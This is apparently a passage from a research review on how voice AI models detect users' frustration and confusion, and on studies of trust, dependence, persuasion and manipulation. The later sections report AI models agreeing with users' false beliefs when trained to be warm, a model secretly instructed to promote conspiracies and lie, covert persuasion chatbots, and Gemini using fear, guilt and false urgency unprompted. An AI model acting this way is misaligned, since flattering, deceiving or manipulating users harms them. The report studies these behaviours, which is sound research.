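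The third explanation is that the detail survives and the model doesn't use it. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested this by training simple classifiers on the numbers inside four open models. In the recordings, the same or nearly the same words were spoken with different emotions, or as a question and a statement. If a classifier can identify the emotion from those numbers, the information must still be there. In eight of 11 combinations of model and recording set, the classifiers could identify the correct category from a late stage of the network. In seven of the 11, the models had this information but used it less than they used a written description of the tone.

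Peng and Nuchged then altered the numbers directly, and the models' answers moved in the predicted direction, which shows that the stored information can influence an answer. The change was crude because it pushed the model towards one answer whether or not that answer was right. One model, Phi-4, did lose much of the emotional information in its encoder, so the second explanation holds for some systems.

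Two other studies of open models had similar results. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that all four models it examined encoded vocal information strongly at first but differed in how they used it later. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) tried to fix the problem by strengthening the audio signal inside the network, but no setting made the models answer from the audio. One of the methods it tried also failed on the task it was designed for, so its failure here is weak evidence about the cause.

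Retraining has worked better. Pang and colleagues gave Audio Flamingo 3 access to several layers of its encoder and trained it to prefer answers that matched the sound over answers that matched the words. Its score on VoxParadox rose from 17.4% to 65.2%. Some of that gain could come from simply rejecting whichever answer matches the words, but the model's score on the ordinary benchmark also rose, from 37.7% to 54.8%.

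Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can't be studied this way, but it correctly answered 78% of VoxParity's questions about the sound and recognised the fear in the bank call. On those recordings, the detail clearly reached the part of the model that produces answers, so the third explanation is the most likely one for its failures to act.

If so, it might help to have the model write down how the caller sounds before it acts, as in Hear2Act. Mangla tried this with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and its score rose by only 0.03, which could be chance. The model's notes tended to understate the caller's emotion. They described an abusive tirade as "frustrated" but civil, and a sobbing caller as stressed and weary. When Mangla supplied an accurate description of the voice instead, the model acted correctly on 66% of emotional calls. The Hear2Act models had answered a much narrower question, whether the customer was satisfied.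 A developer trying this method would probably do better to ask something equally specific.

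## Detecting everyday frustration and confusion

When Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, it said the model would handle frustration and confusion better. Both are usually milder than the anger that actors perform for emotion researchers. The two main studies of everyday frustration tested other Gemini models. Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, along with six models from other developers. *Does the Voice Matter?* (Michael, Ellis and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash on recordings of real patients. The results are a guide to how well Google's recent models detect mild frustration, but 3.1 Flash Live could be better or worse than any of them.

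### One question in four recordings

Luo and colleagues took 353 tasks from standard tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and instruction following. A language model turned each task into a spoken script, then wrote a second version in which the user sounds fed up. The frustrated version of one arithmetic problem begins, "Seriously, can you just actually read this carefully". A speech synthesiser read each script in both a neutral and a frustrated voice, using the same speaker for all four recordings of a task. The resulting 1,412 clips, called VoxAffect, let researchers separate the effect of the words from the effect of the voice.

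Each model received every clip in two separate requests. One asked it to do the task, and the other told it to ignore the words and say whether the voice was neutral or frustrated. Ten people answered the same question about 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks. The table shows how often the two Gemini models and the human listeners chose "frustrated".

| Recording | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Human listeners |
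|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, neutral voice | 0.5% | 1.1% | 25% |
| Neutral words, frustrated voice | 0.8% | 1.1% | 56% |
| Frustrated words, neutral voice | 70.0% | 74.8% | 38% |
| Frustrated words, frustrated voice | 72.5% | 76.7% | 63% |

When the words were neutral, each of the eight models labeled the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Listeners' judgments of the neutral scripts were right 65.3% of the time. The models were right 48–50% of the time on the same excerpts, no better than guessing.

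The listeners' score is also rather low. They missed almost half of the frustrated voices, so a model that detected all of them would do better than human listeners. They missed so many because the synthesiser produced only mild frustration, even though it was instructed to produce a "strongly frustrated and impatient" speaker. Pitch typically rose by less than half a semitone, and people rated the frustrated recordings only 0.73 points higher than the neutral ones on a five-point scale of intensity.

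The models did better with stronger emotion. Luo and colleagues also played them 96 clips of actors speaking neutral sentences in intense anger, and seven of the eight models classified 73–100% of the clips as frustrated. The figure was 92% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. No model classified any of the 96 neutral clips by the same actors as frustrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had similar success with the crying and frightened voices in the staged calls. Someone who tests a voice assistant by shouting at it may therefore overestimate how well it will detect a customer's milder frustration.

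The words also influenced people, but much less than they influenced the models. On the excerpts, frustrated wording in a neutral voice raised the share of "frustrated" answers by 13 percentage points among the listeners and by 42–60 points among the models, which were all told to ignore the words.

Among the quarter of tasks whose two voices differed most in arousal, the frustrated voice made Gemini 3.8 Flash 9 points more likely to answer "frustrated" when the wording was also frustrated, but made no difference when the wording was neutral. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models consider vocal evidence only after the words have raised the possibility of frustration. If so, the models use the voice mainly when the transcript would have been enough to detect frustration.

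### Why an unchanged answer does not prove robustness

The frustrated voice had no detectable effect on task accuracy for seven of the eight models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 84.2% with the neutral voice and 84.5% with the frustrated one. But the model had shown no sign of detecting the irritation, so its stable accuracy is what Luo and colleagues call unperceived invariance, not robustness. A later version that detects frustration better might rush its answers or apologise at length to the same users.

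The wording result is better evidence of robustness. The models recognised frustrated wording in 40–75% of the clips with a neutral voice, and their accuracy still changed by at most four points.

However, asking a model how a voice sounds is an imperfect test, because the sound can affect the model's answers without showing up in its description of the speaker. MiMo-V2.6-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, labelled almost all of the frustrated voices neutral, but it was 7.7 points more accurate when the voice was frustrated.

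Luo and colleagues also checked whether the models became more soothing, which is closer to what Google promised. On the instruction-following tasks, they measured the length of each reply and searched it for conciliatory phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand". No model changed detectably on either measure, even when the wording expressed frustration. However, the models had been told to "answer the audio task exactly", which left them little opportunity to express sympathy.

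To test whether the models represented the frustration internally, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations from each layer of two open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiMo-Audio, much as Peng and Nuchged did. Each classifier had to pick the frustrated recording from a pair that differed only in the voice. Because the frustrated recording was usually shorter, the researchers adjusted the score so that a classifier relying on length alone would get 50%.

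In the middle of the audio encoder, the classifier was right for 67% of pairs in Qwen2.5-Omni and 69% in MiMo-Audio, about as often as a classifier that used 18 ordinary acoustic measurements. Where each model produces its answer, accuracy fell to 61% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 54% for MiMo-Audio, and MiMo-Audio's result is indistinguishable from chance. MiMo-Audio seems to lose most of the information when it compresses the sound into codes for its language model. Qwen2.5-Omni kept some of it to the end, but when the words were neutral, it labeled none of the 353 frustrated voices as frustrated. Outsiders cannot run this test on Google's models, so those models could be failing because they lose the information, because they keep some but don't use it, or for another reason.

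### Frustration on real patient calls

Michael and colleagues studied follow-up calls that an automated agent made to eye patients. Most of the researchers work at the company Ufonia, and they cannot share the internal recordings, so nobody outside can check the labels. They chose calls from a pool of more than 2,000 by looking for low satisfaction ratings and for patients who said they did not want to talk to an automated clinician. Frustration is therefore more common in their sample than in ordinary calls.

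Three annotators independently labelled every patient turn in six calls as frustrated, not frustrated or inconclusive, and the majority label was used. The researchers then drew 75 frustrated and 75 other turns from these calls. One of the annotators labelled 24 further calls alone, which added 564 turns, 65 of them frustrated, for a total of 714 turns from 30 calls. The annotators could listen to what came before and after each turn, while the models received one turn at a time. Nobody asked the patients how they had felt, so a "frustrated" turn is one that sounded frustrated to the annotators.

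About 59% of patients' turns on the service's calls were one or two words long, compared with 13% in IEMOCAP, a well-known collection of acted conversations. One patient answered "No." to a question about pain and said "No." again 18 turns later, when the agent began to recite a summary. The annotators labelled only the second "No." as frustrated, although the two are transcribed identically.

Each model judged every turn three times from the audio and three times from the transcript, and the researchers used the majority verdict for each input. They told the models to consider tone, pacing, pauses and pitch when judging audio, and to go by the words when judging transcripts. The score is the average of the percentage of frustrated turns that the model flagged and the percentage of other turns that it correctly left unflagged, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers then repeated the test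 with the same neutral instruction for both inputs. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each model scored with audio than with the transcript.

| Model | Told to listen for delivery | Same instruction for both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −3.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | −8.6 | −5.7 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | −10.6 | −1.2 |

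The two Gemini 2.5 models together gained 3.0 points from audio when they were told what to listen for, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.0 to 7.5, so there may be no true gain. The losses for the two small open models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, are too large to be explained by chance. With the same instruction for both inputs, no model did reliably better or worse with audio. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score from audio, 70.2%, but this is less impressive given that a classifier using only the number of words the patient said scored 57.3%.

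### A hundred alarms

Results on one-word turns varied widely, which the averages do not show. Annotators labelled 39 of these turns as frustrated. Given the transcript, every model flagged only 3 or 4 of them. Given audio and an instruction to listen for delivery, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 9 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23, while the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 4. Without that instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged only 4.

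Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 23 of the 39 frustrated one-word turns, but also 77 of the 278 that were not frustrated. This means 23% of the turns it flagged were frustrated, roughly double the rate of about 12% among all one-word turns.

The 23% figure is inflated because the researchers balanced the turns from the first six calls. In the other 24 calls, where they kept every usable turn, only about one alarm in eight was right. The share would probably be even lower on ordinary calls, where fewer patients are frustrated. Of the 23 correct alarms, 11 came from a single call.

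Whether this is good enough depends on how the clinic uses the alarms. If it used them to choose which recordings to check, someone could listen to a hundred flagged one-second clips in a few minutes and find 23 frustrated answers, most of which would not be apparent from the transcript. If the agent instead apologised or offered a transfer at each alarm, it would interrupt 77 calm answers.

Audio was also useful for ruling frustration out. Michael and colleagues found that, of the turns both Gemini 2.5 models called calm every time, 13.0% were in fact frustrated when the models worked from transcripts, compared with 6.9% with audio. However, the models cleared only 333 turns with audio, compared with 578 from transcripts, so staff would have more left to review. Almost all of audio's advantage here also disappeared when the instruction did not mention delivery.

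The models' written explanations are not always reliable. In one clip the patient says "No", but Gemini 2.5 Flash described a neutral, even delivery of the word "Hello". A supervisor who read that explanation without playing the clip would have no reason to doubt it.

Training a detector on the calls themselves did not solve the problem. The best detector scored 71.6% overall on patients it had not been trained on, but it flagged none of the 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 added calls. These turns contain little to analyse because a typical one lasts half a second. The researchers tested 88 standard acoustic measures on clips of that length from the calls, and none was reliable by the usual standard.

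### Where the laboratory and the calls disagree

In both studies, the models mostly failed to detect frustration in a speaker's voice when the words were ordinary. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of two models tested in both, detected frustration in 0.8% of VoxAffect's frustrated voices when the words were neutral, and in 10% of the frustrated one-word turns on the patient calls.

The two studies differ on how much instructions help. Luo and colleagues told every model to judge only the voice, and none detected the frustration. When Michael and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to listen for delivery, the number of one-word turns in which it detected frustration rose from 4 to 23. Luo and colleagues did not test that model. It also flagged 28% of the calm one-word turns, so it may be quicker to label people as frustrated.

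The recordings also differ in ways that make detection easier in the patient calls. A VoxAffect clip lasts more than 40 seconds on average and often consists of a multiple-choice question with all its options, which few people would read out to an assistant. A patient's "No" contains almost nothing to distract a model from the voice. Real patients may also have sounded more irritated than the synthesised speech.

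Another result suggests that detection depends heavily on how strongly speakers express emotion. In *Hear2Act*, Liu and colleagues found that people could tell satisfied customers from dissatisfied ones in 92% of synthetic clips, compared with 85% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The same model identified none of the frustrated voices in VoxAffect when the words were neutral. A detection rate is therefore of little use for judging a model unless the tester also reports how well people did on the same recordings.

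In the patient calls, Gemini 3.8 Flash did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash from transcripts but worse from audio. Michael and colleagues treat 3.8 Flash as the successor to Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which are due for retirement. In VoxParity, 3.1 Flash Live also chose the right action less often than the 2.5 model it replaced. A business that depends on a model's sensitivity to tone would need to retest it after every upgrade.

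### Confusion and uncertainty

Confusion is harder to study than frustration because people often don't show it. Much of the evidence comes from tutoring, where researchers usually measure uncertainty about an answer, which is related to confusion but not the same. For example, a caller can be sure of her account number but not understand what the agent just told her.

In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) induced uncertainty by having 20 young native English speakers fill gaps in sentences, such as directions for the Boston subway. Speakers saw the sentence first, then the possible answers. At a beep 1.5 seconds later, they read the whole sentence aloud with the answer they thought best. Some of the vocabulary questions included obscure words like "spoffish". Speakers rated their own certainty from 1 to 5 after each recording, and five listeners rated how certain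 they sounded. There were 600 recordings in total.

Ratings of how certain speakers felt and how certain they sounded had a correlation of only 0.42. In 41% of the recordings, the speaker sounded more certain than they felt by over a point, while the reverse happened in 8%. When the ratings were reduced to "certain" and "uncertain", speakers sounded the way they felt 64% of the time. Some sounded confident however they felt, and others sounded meek even when they were sure.

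A simple classifier sorted the recordings into certain, neutral and uncertain with 69% accuracy. This rose to 75% when it also measured the voice around the words the speaker had been forced to choose. *Learning Multimodal Cues of Children's Uncertainty* cites a separate study of spoken dialogue that also reached 75%. Pon-Barry and Shieber's classifier predicted the listeners' judgments, so even a perfect version would miss many people who were unsure and hid it. An assistant meant to help confused users needs to find these people.

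Pauses are an ambiguous cue for confusion. *Primer* (2026), which describes AI simulations for teaching, warns that a hesitant student may be searching for a precise idea while a fluent one reasons superficially. It also notes that pauses can reflect planning or mental effort as well as uncertainty. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) similarly distinguishes uncertainty, a state of the speaker, from an "um", an event in the recording. Counting "ums" is a poor way to measure uncertainty, especially from an automatic transcript, where the count may be wrong.

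Confusion may be easier to detect from the face than from the voice. *Automatically Detecting Confusion and Conflict During Collaborative Learning* (Ma, Song and Celepkolu, 2024) studied students programming in pairs. Its models predicted conflict better from the voice and confusion better from facial expressions, and they did best with words, pitch and facial expressions together. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live can take in video, so it could in principle use a caller's face, but a phone agent has only the voice.

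Intonation can sometimes determine what a reply means. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026), a robot picks up one of two identical bottles and hears either a firm "Yes!" or a doubtful "Yes?" that means it should switch to the other. A system that processed the sound succeeded in 89% of trials, compared with 70% for one that used a transcript. The robot had only two possible actions, and the reply was always about the bottle, whereas a support agent that hears a doubtful "yes" also has to work out what the caller doubts.

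### What happens when a tutor responds

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh built a spoken physics tutor that responds to students' uncertainty, which it detects from their words, voice and place in the lesson. In *Examining the Impacts of Dialogue Content and System Automation on Affect Models*, Drummond and Litman (2011) tested several versions of the detector on 5,305 turns by 53 students. A trained annotator had labelled about a fifth of the turns uncertain. They scored each version by averaging the share of uncertain turns and the share of other turns it got right. Michael and colleagues later scored frustration detection the same way, so chance is again 50%.

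A detector trained on 6,561 turns from an earlier version of the tutor scored 54.6%. In that version, a hidden person judged the students' answers and uncertainty. A detector trained on only 1,911 turns from the fully automated tutor scored 60.5%, and training on both sets raised the score to 68.3%. Both versions taught the same subject, with fairly small differences in the lessons. If such small differences can affect the score this much, a detector that works on one company's billing calls may not work on another's.

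The hidden person's judgments helped students. In the earlier experiment, those who received a simple extra explanation whenever they were wrong or unsure learned more than the others. In *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Forbes-Riley (2014) tested a tutor in which software made the judgments. One version ignored how students felt, a second responded when they seemed disengaged, and a third responded to both disengagement and uncertainty. If a student answered "gravity" correctly but doubtfully, the third version confirmed the answer and then explained it as though the student had got it wrong.

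The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a student achieved, so a rise from 50% to 75% on the test counted as 50%. The average was 46.6% with the first version, 51.4% with the second and 53.2% with the third. With only 67 students, these differences could easily be due to chance. Men learned more when the tutor responded to disengagement, but women did not. Responding to uncertainty as well brought no further benefit for either group.

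The evidence for a difference between men and women is weak, since some groups had only 7 to 12 students and an earlier experiment with a hidden human had found a benefit for women only. The software's mistakes may also have cancelled out the benefit of responding to uncertainty. Litman and Forbes-Riley had no group in which the tutor responded to uncertainty alone, so their experiment cannot settle the question. It does show that a system can detect a user's state, respond sensibly and still make little difference to the user.

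### Differences between speakers

The speakers in these studies vary little. VoxAffect has 55 synthetic voices, 54 American and one British. Pon-Barry and Shieber's speakers were about 22 years old on average, and the physics students in the 2014 experiment were all native English speakers at college. Google lists more than 90 supported languages, which cover a far wider range of people.

Even within the patient calls, scores depended more on the person speaking than on the model. For a given model and input, the standard deviation of the score across calls was between 7 and 19 points, compared with about 5 across the ten combinations of model and input. Agreement among annotators also varied by call. In one of the first six calls they agreed unanimously on 61% of turns, and in another on 88%. An average score of 70% could therefore mean that a system works well for some patients and hardly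 at all for others.

Older people are largely missing from the recordings used to train emotion recognisers. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) cites a survey in which only 5 of 92 datasets included adults over 65. *CO-VADA* (2025), a proposal for reducing bias, cites evidence that emotion recognisers score higher for female speakers than for male ones.

The other differences it lists mostly concern recognising words. Speech recognisers make more mistakes with children, elderly people, people with speech disorders such as dysarthria, and speakers of African American English, Scottish English and other varieties less common in training data. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested two systems that transcribe speech sounds instead of words. In one dataset of American speakers, both made the most errors with the accent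 groups labelled "Latino" and "Asian", while differences between age groups were small.

A model could transcribe speech wrongly and still recognise the emotion correctly, or the reverse. But the models in both frustration studies relied heavily on the words, so mishearing a word can easily lead to misjudging the speaker's mood. A speech-to-speech model avoids the separate transcript but can still mishear, and *Primer* lists noise, echo, overlapping speech and unfamiliar vocabulary among the causes.

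Ordinary speech habits could also be mistaken for emotion. Someone speaking a second language may pause to find a word, and an agent that treats pauses as confusion would keep offering that person simpler explanations. Pon-Barry and Shieber reduced this problem by measuring pitch and loudness relative to each speaker's own average. They had 30 recordings of each person to work from, but an agent needs a long time to establish an average for a new caller who says little more than "yes" and "no".

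The models scored about eight points lower on the patient calls than on acted speech of similar length, but the phone line's poor sound quality does not seem to explain the gap. When Michael and colleagues passed acted recordings through a simulated telephone channel, which removes much of the high-frequency sound, one model's score fell from 83.3% to 82.2% and another's rose from 80.0% to 83.3%.

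## Experiments on users' trust, dependence and opinions

Suppose a man describes a rash to a voice assistant in a worried voice, and the assistant answers gently. He may trust its advice more because it sounded kind. He may also start talking to it every evening, or buy the cream it recommends. Trust, emotional dependence and changed choices can occur separately, since someone can rely on a voice for company and still ignore its medical advice. Researchers have run large experiments on all three, but mostly with typed conversations. The main trial with speech varied many things besides whether the assistant responded to feelings.

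### Four weeks of talking to ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers worked at MIT and four at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned participants to type, to speak with a "neutral" voice that had a professional manner, or to speak with an "engaging" voice that was more responsive and expressive. They also assigned some participants a daily topic, either personal, such as what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. The others could talk about anything.

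Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. Emotional dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Problematic use meant compulsive use that harmed the rest of a person's life.

| Version of ChatGPT | Average use per day | Replies that showed empathy | Replies that validated the user's feelings |
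|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 minutes | 47% | 15% |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 minutes | 29% | 9% |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 minutes | 43% | 11% |

People spent 42% longer with the engaging voice than with text, yet the typed replies showed slightly more empathy. A language model produced the counts in the last two columns, presumably from transcripts, so it would have missed any empathy expressed only through tone of voice.

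Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those who used either voice ended the month with less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those who typed. The differences were small. The largest was in dependence, where the engaging voice had a coefficient of −0.11, or about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 if the coefficient is in scale points.

Comparing people with equal use also creates a problem, because the voices led people to talk for longer. If longer use makes people more dependent, adjusting for time hides one way a voice could do harm. Comparing the randomised groups directly, without that adjustment, would avoid this.

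Heavier users of every version were lonelier, saw other people less, and had higher scores for dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused these problems. Someone whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more. The advantages of the voices also faded with heavier use, and the neutral voice had worse results than the more emotional one. People who spent a long time with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than comparable people who typed.

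Even the heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an AI companion for hours. It also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month across the groups, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, gives two further reasons for caution. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so any attachment formed by then became part of the baseline. Nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so some of their extra talking may have been due to curiosity.

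Participants given personal topics finished slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with more dependence. The sex of the voice may also matter. ChatGPT spoke to each participant in a randomly chosen male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and those who heard a voice of the opposite sex ended up lonelier (a coefficient of 0.17) and more dependent (0.16). Both differences are larger than any between the voices and text, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons, some of which will look important by chance.

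### What users believe about the assistant

At the end of the month, participants also rated how much they trusted the chatbot. Those who trusted it more were more dependent on it. The researchers measured trust and dependence at the same time, so either may have led to the other.

Two other ratings are more relevant to emotion detection. People who thought the chatbot recognised their negative feelings and expressed concern about them spent more time with other people. Those who thought it came to share their feelings were more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues treat both results as hypotheses for later experiments. If they hold up, it may be safer for an assistant to say "You sound upset" than "Hearing that makes me sad too".

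Although the engaging voice sounded more emotionally involved, it seemed worse at noticing when someone wanted it to stop. A language model judged that 14% of its messages ignored the user's boundaries, for example by failing to recognise that the person was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3% of typed messages. The researchers suggest that the voice may have cut people off before they had put their thoughts into words.

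None of these experiments isolates the effect of an assistant detecting emotion in a user's voice. The engaging voice differed from the neutral one in both tone and wording, and it drew people into more small talk and fewer factual questions. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same assistant, voice and instructions. The assistant would receive half of the users' speech as they spoke it, while software would first re-speak the other half's words in a flat tone. Any difference in trust or dependence would then come from what the assistant detected in the users' voices.

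### Warm models make more mistakes

People benefit from trusting an assistant only if it is trustworthy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer manner makes a model less accurate. They took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five language models on the rewritten conversations. Then they asked the original and retrained models the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

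In one example, a user writes that they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them politely. The warm model says it is sorry to hear they feel that way, then agrees that the Earth is flat.

The researchers varied what the user added to each question. The table shows how much more often the warm models gave wrong answers than the originals did.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
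|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11 |
| A mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

On plain questions, error rates rose by less than the 10 to 30 percentage points given in the paper's abstract, but this was still a relative increase of about 60% on average. The warm models did roughly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests would probably have missed the problem.

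Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, so warmth is the most likely cause of the warm models' extra errors. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length barely changed the result.

It is less clear how far this applies to a phone agent, because the models exchanged only text and the users stated their feelings in words. A model that heard sadness in a voice might make the same mistakes, or it might not use the sadness at all, as speech models often don't. Anger did not increase errors beyond the effect of warmth alone, which is mildly reassuring for customer service, since a frustrated caller is closer to angry than to sad. The greater danger there is that a sympathetic agent will agree with a caller's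 mistaken belief, such as that a policy covers water damage.

Businesses usually set an agent's manner through written instructions rather than by retraining the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tested this approach by instructing two models to be warm. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with retraining, but when users stated a mistaken belief, errors still rose by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in the other. A company that tells its agent to be warm should therefore retest it on conversations in which customers state mistaken beliefs.

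Users may not notice when a friendly assistant misleads them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers secretly instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model changed average belief substantially in both directions. Participants who heard arguments for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported greater trust in AI, than those who heard arguments against it.

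A later correction reversed the false beliefs, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. But users' trust in the model clearly did not reflect its accuracy. Together with the results on warmth, this suggests that an assistant could become friendlier and less accurate without its users trusting it less. None of these experiments tested both parts of that inference on the same people.

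### How AI changes opinions and raises donations

The best evidence on persuasion comes from typed conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did, while the AI moved them about 13.

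In another experiment, AI competed with fundraisers from a British firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by 21.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of the AI's advantage in changing opinions to the amount of information it delivered. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, as the share of false claims barely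 correlated with their sense that the other side had lied.

This matters for a voice assistant because speech is slow. At an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute, one 294-word reply would take two minutes to say. The unrestricted AI gave about six and a half replies per conversation, or nearly 13 minutes of talking, and few people would listen that long. Speech is still about four times as fast as the restricted AI, which delivered roughly 36 words a minute. If information explains the advantage, a spoken assistant should lose some of that advantage, but perhaps not all.

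The systems did not measure anyone's emotions during the conversations. After the donation chats, participants rated how far their partner had stirred their feelings, and they rated the AI higher than the fundraisers. But they also rated the AI higher on all six other persuasive techniques, with the largest differences in making a concrete plan to give and building up from small commitments to larger ones. The researchers note that people who have been persuaded may rate their persuader highly on everything.

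The debates are further weak evidence that emotional skill was not decisive. In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach and may have turned to stories when facts were not working.

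The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation chats, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

In 2024, OpenAI tested how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was on political topics and reported in the model's system card that it was no more persuasive than a human speaker. Models have improved so much since then that the result is mainly of historical interest.

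### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

People in these experiments knew that someone was arguing with them. A voice assistant that exploited emotion would more likely do so covertly, during conversations about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence on 3,160 people. Some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and a third group did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

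Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The abstract describes the system as a chatbot and doesn't mention speech or measuring emotion, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about voice assistants.

The covert effect is small partly because most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot. They discuss purchases more often. An assistant that helps someone choose a phone plan can naturally bring up the product it is meant to sell, and the customer has already decided to listen.

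In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in experiments has not carried over to the real world. The eight-week experiment, which appeared a week later, supports that view, at least for politics. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and that it is hard to hold people's attention that long without paying them. But covert influence is hard to observe from outside, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

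### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

Google DeepMind distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and reasons they can examine, from manipulation, which tries to get around their reasoning, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's evaluation method and applies it to Gemini 3 Pro. Its nine studies covered public policy, investment and health, and involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

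In the American investment study, a participant divides an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. She then exchanges at least five messages with Gemini, which has secret instructions to favour one of the funds. Afterwards she divides the money again and decides whether to stake a real $1 bonus on her choice. The researchers later reveal that there was no investment. A control group reads cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to the model.

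Gemini's instructions came in two versions. One gave it a goal and told it not to deceive anyone. The other also told it to use manipulative techniques. The researchers tracked eight of these: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one of the manipulative techniques when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% did when its instructions gave it only a goal. Gemini can therefore use manipulation even when a developer hasn't requested it. More frequent manipulation did not reliably change more people's minds, and in many comparisons the two versions of the instructions worked equally well. Talking to Gemini had its strongest effects on investment decisions and its weakest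 on health.

Appeals to fear and guilt, the techniques that depend most directly on emotion, were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. People may resent being frightened, or Gemini may have tried to frighten people who were already resisting, in which case the appeals to fear did not cause the smaller change. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number they tested, so some could be due to chance.

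The method covers only text, and the model had no information about how participants felt except what they typed. Akbulut and colleagues leave audio to future research, along with highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

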